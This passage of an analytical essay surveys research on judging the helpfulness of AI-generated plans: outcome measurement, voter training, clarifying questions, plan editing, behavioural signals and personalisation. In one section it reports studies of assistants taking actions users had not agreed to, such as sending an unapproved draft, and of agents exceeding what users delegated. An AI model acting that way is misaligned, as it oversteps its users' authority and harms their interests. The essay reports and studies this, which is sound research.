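Outcome feedback avoids errors of judgment, provided that someone can say what counts as success, but it is expensive to collect from people. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their user study, or about $13 for each of the 300 pairs of plans, and seven attempts per plan still left many labels unreliable. ToolRM, a reward model for tool calls, was trained on about 30,000 pairs. Measuring that many pairs with people would cost about $400,000 at the same rate, which is based on Planorama's questions, and those took three minutes at most. Measurement is much cheaper when an agent carries out the plans and a program can check the results, but an agent's results are a poor substitute when the user will do the work herself.

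A developer who only wants to know whether a new planner is better than the old one needs far fewer measurements. She can have both planners write a plan for each of many tasks, measure the results on a random sample, and collect cheap votes on all of them. Statisticians call a cheap signal used in this way a *control variate*. The adjusted estimate of the new planner's advantage is

average measured advantage in the sample − b × (average vote lead in the sample − average vote lead on all tasks)

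where b is how much the measured advantage typically rises when the vote lead rises by one point. Suppose the new planner succeeds 6 points more often in the sample. Its lead in the votes is 20 points in the sample but only 10 points overall, so the sample probably contains tasks that happened to suit it. If b is 0.05, the adjusted advantage is 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 points. The votes affect the estimate only through the difference between the sample and the rest, so a bias that is the same in both cancels out.

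How much this adjustment helps depends on the correlation ρ between the votes and the measured results. If many more tasks have votes than measurements, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ². The table uses the formula for choosing among several plans to convert agreement rates into correlations.

| Agreement rate of the cheap signal | ρ | Reduction in variance | Measured tasks that do the work of 1,000 |
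|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (users' votes in Planorama) | 0.125 | 1.6% | 984 |
| 57% (the same, corrected for noisy labels) | 0.22 | 4.8% | 952 |
| 40% (reward models and the agent's results) | −0.31 | 9.5% | 905 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 500 |

At 54%, votes on thousands of plans would save 16 measured tasks out of 1,000, worth about $210 at Planorama's prices. The votes are therefore worth using if users already cast them for free, but not worth paying for.

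A signal that is reliably wrong is more useful here than one that is close to guessing. The reward models gave higher scores to plans that worked worse for the agent, so using them to choose plans is dangerous. But once the developer has measured a sample, b comes out negative, and the reward models' scores reduce the variance about six times as much as the votes do.

Balepur and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes only in selected cases. This makes sense for training, where a developer might pick pairs on which the votes and a reward model disagree, or pairs where a failure would have serious consequences. The developer would still need a separate random sample to find out how helpful the plans are overall, because the selected cases aren't typical.

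### Training voters and rewording the question

Another approach keeps the votes but tries to improve how people cast them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with their driving game, in which a voter can compare two short clips by the points scored so far or by the quality of the driver's decisions. They tried several ways to push people towards one rule or the other. The table shows whether votes moved towards the intended rule, compared with a control group.

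| Intervention | People per group | Towards points so far | Towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate the figure | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then collect votes in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

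Showing people the figures works only in an experiment, because the developer would already have to know what people value. Teaching worked well within one game. When people had to learn a second game, those who had learned the harder rule, the one about decisions, reported more trouble concentrating, and their votes didn't change. Changing the question is by far the easiest option, but its effects were small and sometimes unintended. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the car would end up. The only significant shift was towards judging the driver's decisions instead.

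Getting people to follow a rule doesn't guarantee a better agent, either. People trained to compare the points scored so far followed that rule closely, but agents that learned from their votes did worse than agents that learned from an untrained control group. This is probably because the points scored in short clips don't show enough about what the car should do in the long run. The control group already voted more in line with the quality of decisions than with points, although most training algorithms assume the opposite.

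All the participants had first learned exactly how the game awards points, so they could work out which clip was better. The only open question was which voting rule they would use. Someone choosing between two budget plans may not know that Plan A gives a wrong total, and no voting rule will help her find the error.

Voters could be trained by practicing forecasting. They would repeatedly read two plans, pick one, and then learn which had worked better. Planorama's data would be enough to try this. Balepur and colleagues suggest teaching users to resist superficial features, which might also help, but removing a bias doesn't give voters new information. If voters' mistakes became unrelated but each voter still picked the better plan only 52% of the time, a majority vote among 19 voters would be right about 57% of the time, compared with the 54% that the actual votes achieved.

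### Asking what the user wants

An assistant can also ask users about their goals, which they know better than anyone, instead of asking them to predict how a plan will turn out. But it is hard to know what to ask. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues study requirements that people leave out because they assume any plan will meet them. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. She wants to see the city centre on the way but doesn't mention it, because she thinks every route crosses the river and goes through the centre. The agent knows about the metro, which she has never heard of, and takes her there underground, so she misses the city centre.

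The household budget could go wrong in the same way. If the user has always added up her spending by hand, she has seen every purchase as she went. An agent that imports only the category totals would not show her the individual purchases, which she valued seeing but never thought to request.

Tulli and colleagues call a state that every route to the goal passes through a *bottleneck*. Their method takes a set of possible beliefs the user might have about the task, finds the bottlenecks under each, and treats these as goals she may not have stated. If one plan can satisfy all of them, the agent doesn't ask anything. Otherwise it picks questions so as to keep the expected number low. The expected cost of asking about a possible goal s is

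cost of the question + P(yes) × expected cost after a yes + P(no) × expected cost after a no

Suppose roadworks mean the agent can take the tourist across the river or through the centre, but not both. There is a 20% chance that she cares about the centre and a 50% chance that she cares about the river. If the agent first asks whether she cares about the centre, it can stop asking if she says no and take her across the river. It has to ask about the river only if she says yes, so it needs 1.2 questions on average. Asking about the river first would take 1.5.

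In simulated grid worlds with 16 squares, this reduced the average number of questions from 3.7–4.8 to 2.0–3.3. In mazes with 64 squares, the average fell from 11.6 to 3.2, but part of the calculation took about five minutes. A household budget has far more possible states, so a practical agent would need a faster way to guess what the user assumes. Tulli and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for the user.

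They also showed 54 people videos of two robots. One asked about every possible detail (22 questions for a guided tour and 5 for fetching coffee), and the other asked a single question that the method had selected. When asked which robot they would buy, 68.5% chose the one that asked a single question. This is a stated preference, and people might well prefer a robot that asks less even if it served them worse. The study didn't measure whether either robot did a better job for them.

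In the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues, people answered most of the planning agent's questions and needed fewer corrections afterwards. But questions about goals can't reveal a fault in the plan for achieving them. If the agent asked the user whether she wants an accurate total, she would say yes and learn nothing about Plan A. It would do better to ask for a fact she knows and it lacks, such as whether the £900 payment from her bank account was for the card bill.

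### Letting users edit the plan

An edit carries more information than a vote because it shows which step the user objected to and what she wanted instead. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a tool that displays a plan as a diagram in which each step is assigned to an agent for maths, code, search or common sense. Users can edit the diagram directly, comment on the whole plan or on selected steps, and have the model merge or split steps.

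Thirteen people from an industry research lab repaired flawed plans with AMBIPOM and with a simpler version that lacked the options for selecting, merging and splitting steps. They made slightly better plans with the simpler version, contrary to what He and colleagues expected. The extra options did save effort, and commenting on selected steps reduced the number of exchanges. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. People inspected intermediate results carefully early in a session, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible.

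Once users find a fault in a plan, they also need the model to correct it properly. To test this, He and colleagues broke working plans in known ways and gave a model the instruction that would repair each one. They then carried out the repaired plans for maths problems and counted the correct answers.

| How the model revised the plan | All repairs | Adding a missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84% | 86% |
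| Rewrote only the selected steps | 55% | 13% |
| Rewrote only the selected steps, with the whole plan in view | 66% | 38% |
| Wrote a series of small edits | 55% | 27% |

Plan A needs a missing step added. For this type of repair, changing only the selected part of the plan failed far more often in this test than a complete rewrite, because the new step has to fit with the steps around it. A user who spotted the double count might reasonably expect selecting the step that adds up the totals to be the safest fix, since the rest of the plan stays the same. But a complete rewrite also changed few of the other steps, at most 3% on average for any type of repair.

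Editing helps most when users can see what is wrong with a plan, which they often can't. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people's edits made some perfect plans worse. Developers who used Waypoint got more of their requests followed, but they already knew what they wanted to request. An agent trained on edits would learn from the faults users notice, much as it does from votes, but it would also learn which steps users objected to.

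### Mouse movements and gaze

Developers might also infer what people think from how they read, without asking them anything. Only 1% to 3% of users click a thumbs up or thumbs down, according to research that Chang, Gomez and colleagues cite in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). They recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers reading chatbot answers and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. The workers asked about topics they had heard of but didn't know well, and in 695 cases they chose between two answers.

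Models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time. A different type of model reached 64% with mouse and gaze data, 63% with mouse data alone, and 61% with gaze data alone. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, where people have to scroll, and a website can record it without a camera.

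Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse movements raised the average score by 0.35, but adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the choices people had actually made raised the score by only 0.11. The comparison between predicted and actual choices isn't quite fair, because the predictions came with a degree of confidence, which let the researchers use a training method that gives more weight to clear cases.

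The scores also came from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't always agree with people. In a small check with 30 prompts, people scored one set of answers 0.41 points lower after the model writing them was trained on text-based predictions, while GPT-4.1-mini scored them 0.47 points higher. When that model was trained on mouse and gaze data instead, both people and GPT-4.1-mini gave higher scores.

None of this shows that mouse movements reveal what helps. Chang and colleagues trained their model to predict which answer people would choose, so at best it would reproduce their choices. If the same accuracy carried over to plans, the signal would match users' votes 64% of the time, and the votes match the more helpful plan about 54% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the signal would pick the more helpful plan

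0.64 × 0.54 + 0.36 × 0.46 = 51%

of the time. The reading data might still contain information about help that the votes miss. A long pause over one step, for example, could mean that the user likes it or that she doesn't understand it, and a model trained on how well she later carries out the plan might learn to tell these apart. Nobody in this study carried out a plan, so the data can't settle it.

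Users' behaviour after the work begins is more promising, because it comes from using the result rather than reading the plan. In RealHumanEval, whether programmers kept suggested code was a better guide to the time it saved than whether they accepted it. An agent could similarly record whether a user undoes its changes or corrects the total by hand. These signals are still imperfect, since someone who hasn't noticed the double count will leave the £2,900 unchanged.

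Recording such behaviour costs developers little, but users may object. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

### What each remedy can repair

Checking the total against the account balances would catch the double count in Plan A. Showing the user both totals or asking how she pays her card bill would probably alert her to it. The other remedies would help only if she noticed the problem herself.

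| Remedy | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Showing results before the vote | Misplaced optimism, and the incentive to encourage it | Mistakes that the results don't reveal |
| Asking again later | Judgments that people made before acting on the advice | Ignorance of how the other plan would have turned out |
| Measuring a sample | Errors of judgment, whatever their cause | Disagreement about what to measure |
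| Training voters to follow a rule | Votes based on a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes | Ignorance of what a plan will do |
| Asking about goals | Requirements that the user left out | Faults in how the plan pursues them |
| Editing plans | Faults that the user can see | Faults that appear only when someone carries out the plan |
| Recording how people read | A shortage of votes | Mistakes in the votes it learns to predict |

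## Whether task success is the right measure of help

Data on some results of a plan can't show whether those are the right results to measure. Balepur and colleagues measured only accuracy and speed in Planorama, although they mention in their introduction that plans can also teach problem-solving and reduce mental effort. Leaving out those benefits hardly matters for a trivia question. In other tasks, a measure that leaves out something users care about will make some sensible votes look like mistakes.

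### What speed and accuracy leave out

Suppose a user in Manchester wants to get to Paris for a dinner on Friday. She could fly or take two trains. Both plans cost £180, take six hours door to door, and get her there in time 97 times out of 100. She prefers the trains because flying frightens her. Running each plan another thousand times wouldn't show that the trains are better for her, because her preference is the only evidence of it. In a study like Planorama, her vote would count as right or wrong by luck.

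Now suppose the trains get her there in time only 95 times out of 100. Flying is now the better plan if we judge by success alone, but if missing the dinner would be as bad for her as losing £200, the extra 2% risk of missing it is only as bad as losing £4. She should take the trains if avoiding the flight is worth more than £4 to her, as it surely is for someone afraid of flying.

Her preference is good evidence here because she already knows that flying frightens her. If she had picked the trains because she expected to get a day's work done on them, her preference would depend on a forecast that could easily be wrong.

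*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much task success and user satisfaction differ when agents do tasks in a web browser. A language model played 44 invented users, who each asked for tasks in their own words and rated the results from 1 to 5. The agent met every requirement of the original task in 646 runs, but only 62.7% of these got the top rating, and 25.9% got a 3 or less. When the agent received the original instruction unchanged, 84.1% of fully successful runs got the top rating.

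Sometimes the success measure was wrong. One invented user, an older person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped to let the user confirm, and the user gave it 5 out of 5, but the automatic check recorded a failure because the offer hadn't been sent. Such requested stops made up 11.2% of the cases in which an agent scored lower for an invented user than on the original instruction.

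But satisfaction was misleading too. In 800 runs where the agent failed a task on a website, such as placing an order, simulated users at first believed that 56% of the tasks were done. This fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. These percentages may not hold for real users.

Success rates also don't measure the risks an agent takes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on errands and on traps meant to prompt actions the user hadn't agreed to. In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about an unapproved draft, and the assistant should ask before sending it. With only basic instructions, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of the errands, 50% and 51%, but GLM avoided unagreed actions in 59% of the trap runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 72%. The researchers work for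 Wajo, whose own assistant came out best in the study, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour either of these two models.

Some violations concern how the agent reaches the goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists ways agents fail their users, including going beyond what the user understood she had delegated and being hard to pause or redirect. In one example, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The new photo might have passed a check limited to whether it looked professional.

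Effort matters to users as well. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on unfamiliar code with either a coding agent or an assistant that only answered questions. With the agent, average completion time fell by 61.7% and reported workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Measuring only correctness would have missed the savings in time and effort. Appelt and Glauben also noted that people using the agent moved from working with it to passively watching it, which could erode their skills.

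### Students who finished the work but understood less of it

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board. Half, assigned at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

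The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code from memory. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. The researchers hadn't told them to expect the quiz or the second task.

Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements than students who used the chatbot, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz (p < 0.002). With a gap of 0.8, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 71% of the time.

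| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick out your own code from two versions | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Say what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest gap by far was in whether students recognised their own code. Agent users were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two versions did the same thing, so these questions partly tested whether students remembered what they had typed, and someone can understand a program without remembering how a line was written. The groups did equally well on the questions about changing the code, which are closer to what a person needs to know to check an agent's work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues suggest that these questions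 may have been too easy, though both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. The gap in knowing what the code is for is better evidence of a loss of understanding.

In the second task, agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher than chatbot users, with a margin of error of 20 points. The researchers estimate that starting with better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less lowered them by about 20, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. In their model, neither effect accounts for the remaining 6 points. These two estimates are less certain than the quiz result, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not how well students understood their code. Students with high quiz scores may also have been better at extending code for other reasons.

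Both groups still preferred the agent to the chatbot. When asked what they would want for new tasks, students who had used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, and the option to switch between them 4.1.

Agent users also reported understanding their code less well, so they were at least partly aware of the problem. Across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of about 0.58 with their quiz scores, which is higher than for most self-assessments in earlier studies. One student rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Another saw little point in learning things that the AI could build for her.

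This result counts against relying on either users' preferences or success on the first task, since both would have led a developer to choose the agent despite the students' loss of understanding. Because the two measures agreed, a developer who checked both would probably have been confident in the choice, and measuring the first task more carefully wouldn't have revealed the loss. Asking the students whether they understood their code did reveal it, because that question separated understanding from speed and ease.

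Whether the students chose badly depends on what they need the code for. Someone making a game for fun may reasonably not care how the code works, while someone who has to explain it in an exam should care a lot. The students also seem to have rated the tools before the quiz and the second task, so they hadn't yet had to work on the code without the agent.

The study compared two tools rather than two plans, and the researchers suggest testing plan mode next. Reading a plan might help a user understand the code that follows, but only if she reads it carefully. The seven agent users who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the quiz, compared with 62% for the six who accepted edits by moving on to the next prompt. The first group already knew more about web programming, but still scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%.

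### Who decides what counts as help

If users prefer the agent and a developer gives them the chatbot for their own good, they can fairly call that paternalistic. Balepur and colleagues warn of this "eat your veggies" effect in their own proposal. They would keep the helpful plan and use people's preferences to make it more appealing. This works for the household budget, where nobody wants a wrong total and the only open question is how to present the right one. It doesn't work for the traveller who is afraid of flying, because they object to the flight itself.

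A more general reply is to use the user's preferences to set the goals and measured outcomes to choose the plan. The traveller says she wants to reach Paris by Friday evening without flying, and the developer uses measured results to find the plan that does this most reliably. This respects her choices about her own life without requiring her to predict which trains will be late.

Measuring help gets harder when the user wants to learn. Suppose the user with the household budget wants to be able to do it herself. She would learn by sorting the entries, so an agent that sorts them perfectly for her gives her a correct total but not the skill. The developer can still measure whether a plan serves her goal, for example by seeing how she manages next month's budget alone. But he has to know her goal before choosing the measure, and then wait a month for the result.

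In a second experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and they weren't significantly faster on average. Participants who handed all their coding to the AI were somewhat faster but learned less. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers, and those who learned more also used the AI to build understanding, for example by asking follow-up questions or requesting explanations. So the same assistant can help or hinder learning depending on how people use it, and a score for the finished code doesn't measure that difference.

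Another reply to the charge of paternalism is to let users choose among plans that work. The developer might test ten plans, drop any that succeed less than 95% of the time, and show the user the rest. This would remove Plan A, which double-counts the card bill, and leave the traveller to choose between the trains and the flight. It would need more testing than Planorama did, though, because a plan that works 80% of the time still has a 21% chance of succeeding in seven runs out of seven.

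This filter can remove the plan that would teach a learner more. Students with the chatbot met fewer of the requirements in the first task but ended up with a better understanding, so a developer who kept only the tools with the best results would have removed the chatbot. A lower threshold would keep it, but most users would probably still pick the agent.

The remaining option is to let users set the measure themselves, by saying how much they care about accuracy, time and understanding. This is the least paternalistic option, but it still requires some forecasting. Suppose a plan that teaches the user to do her budget takes 30 minutes longer than having the agent do it, and saves her 10 minutes each time she later has to do or check a budget herself. She recovers the extra time after three such occasions. To decide how much weight to give understanding, she has to guess how often they will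 arise, and they may never arise if the agent is always available and reliable. If she values understanding for its own sake, she doesn't need this guess, but only she can say how much it is worth.

A student may also say on Monday that she wants to learn, then ask the agent on Thursday night to write everything, and it isn't obvious which request the agent should follow. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues suggest that when users just paste in the task's requirements, as they did in 79% of prompts, the agent could nudge them to review their code and rewrite the prompt in more technical terms. Someone with a deadline would find this infuriating. The nudges would be easier to defend if the student had turned them on herself and could turn them off, which also fits with students liking the option to switch.

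### Personalised training

Developers could also try to learn each user's goals from their past choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on everyone's votes together produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, training on the combined votes serves the 60%. In Gârbacea's view, respecting individual preferences supports users' autonomy as well as making models more useful. She would still keep the same safety limits for everyone, because personalised systems could manipulate people or trap them in their existing views.

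One of the methods she describes splits a reward model's score into two parts:

score for this user = shared part + personal part

The personal part could learn that this user avoids flights when it is trained on the trip to Paris, but on the household budget it might learn only that she likes short plans. Its predictions of her votes would then improve while the agent kept giving her wrong totals. Planorama gives some reason to worry about this, because participants did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had picked.

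A personalised agent can also adjust its style without helping the user more. When Li, Cao and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the profiles of the invented users, it wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older users. Its completion of information tasks fell by 2.7 points overall and by 7 points for the older users. On tasks that required actions, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

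*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found problems of this kind using data from real conversations. Models inferred facts about users from very little evidence, for example that someone was learning French because of one translation request. Even when the models had relevant facts about a user, human judges rated the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, although AI judges mostly rated it better. In a small test, a second model flagged doubtful inferences and the first model revised them, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

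A personalised reward model should also distinguish one user's needs from another's. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired answers that met a particular user's criteria with answers that ignored them. The best reward model picked the right answer up to 76% of the time, even though the models were given no information about the user in this test. They must have been relying on qualities that would appeal to almost anyone, and human judges did rate the rejected answers somewhat lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to an overlap between personal and general criteria. A developer could check for this by giving the model another user's profile. If the accuracy stays the same, the model isn't using the profile.

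Personalisation seems most promising for how an agent interacts with its user, where a preference is less of a prediction about what will help. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 such preferences, including how often the agent should ask for confirmation and how much of its work it should show. Agents that took these into account got experience ratings 7.6% higher on average. But both the users and the judges were language models, so this mainly shows that agents can adapt in the intended way.

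A developer would need to show that each user gets better results, by her own standards, with plans chosen for her than with generic ones. One user can't supply enough data. If personalised plans succeed 80% of the time and generic ones 70%, reliably detecting the difference takes about 290 tasks with each kind of plan, or 48 years of monthly budgets in total. The developer would have to pool data from users who share a goal. For example, he could ask people whether they want to learn to do their own budgets, and randomly give those who say yes either a plan that teaches them or a generic one. A month later, he could test how well they budget without the agent.
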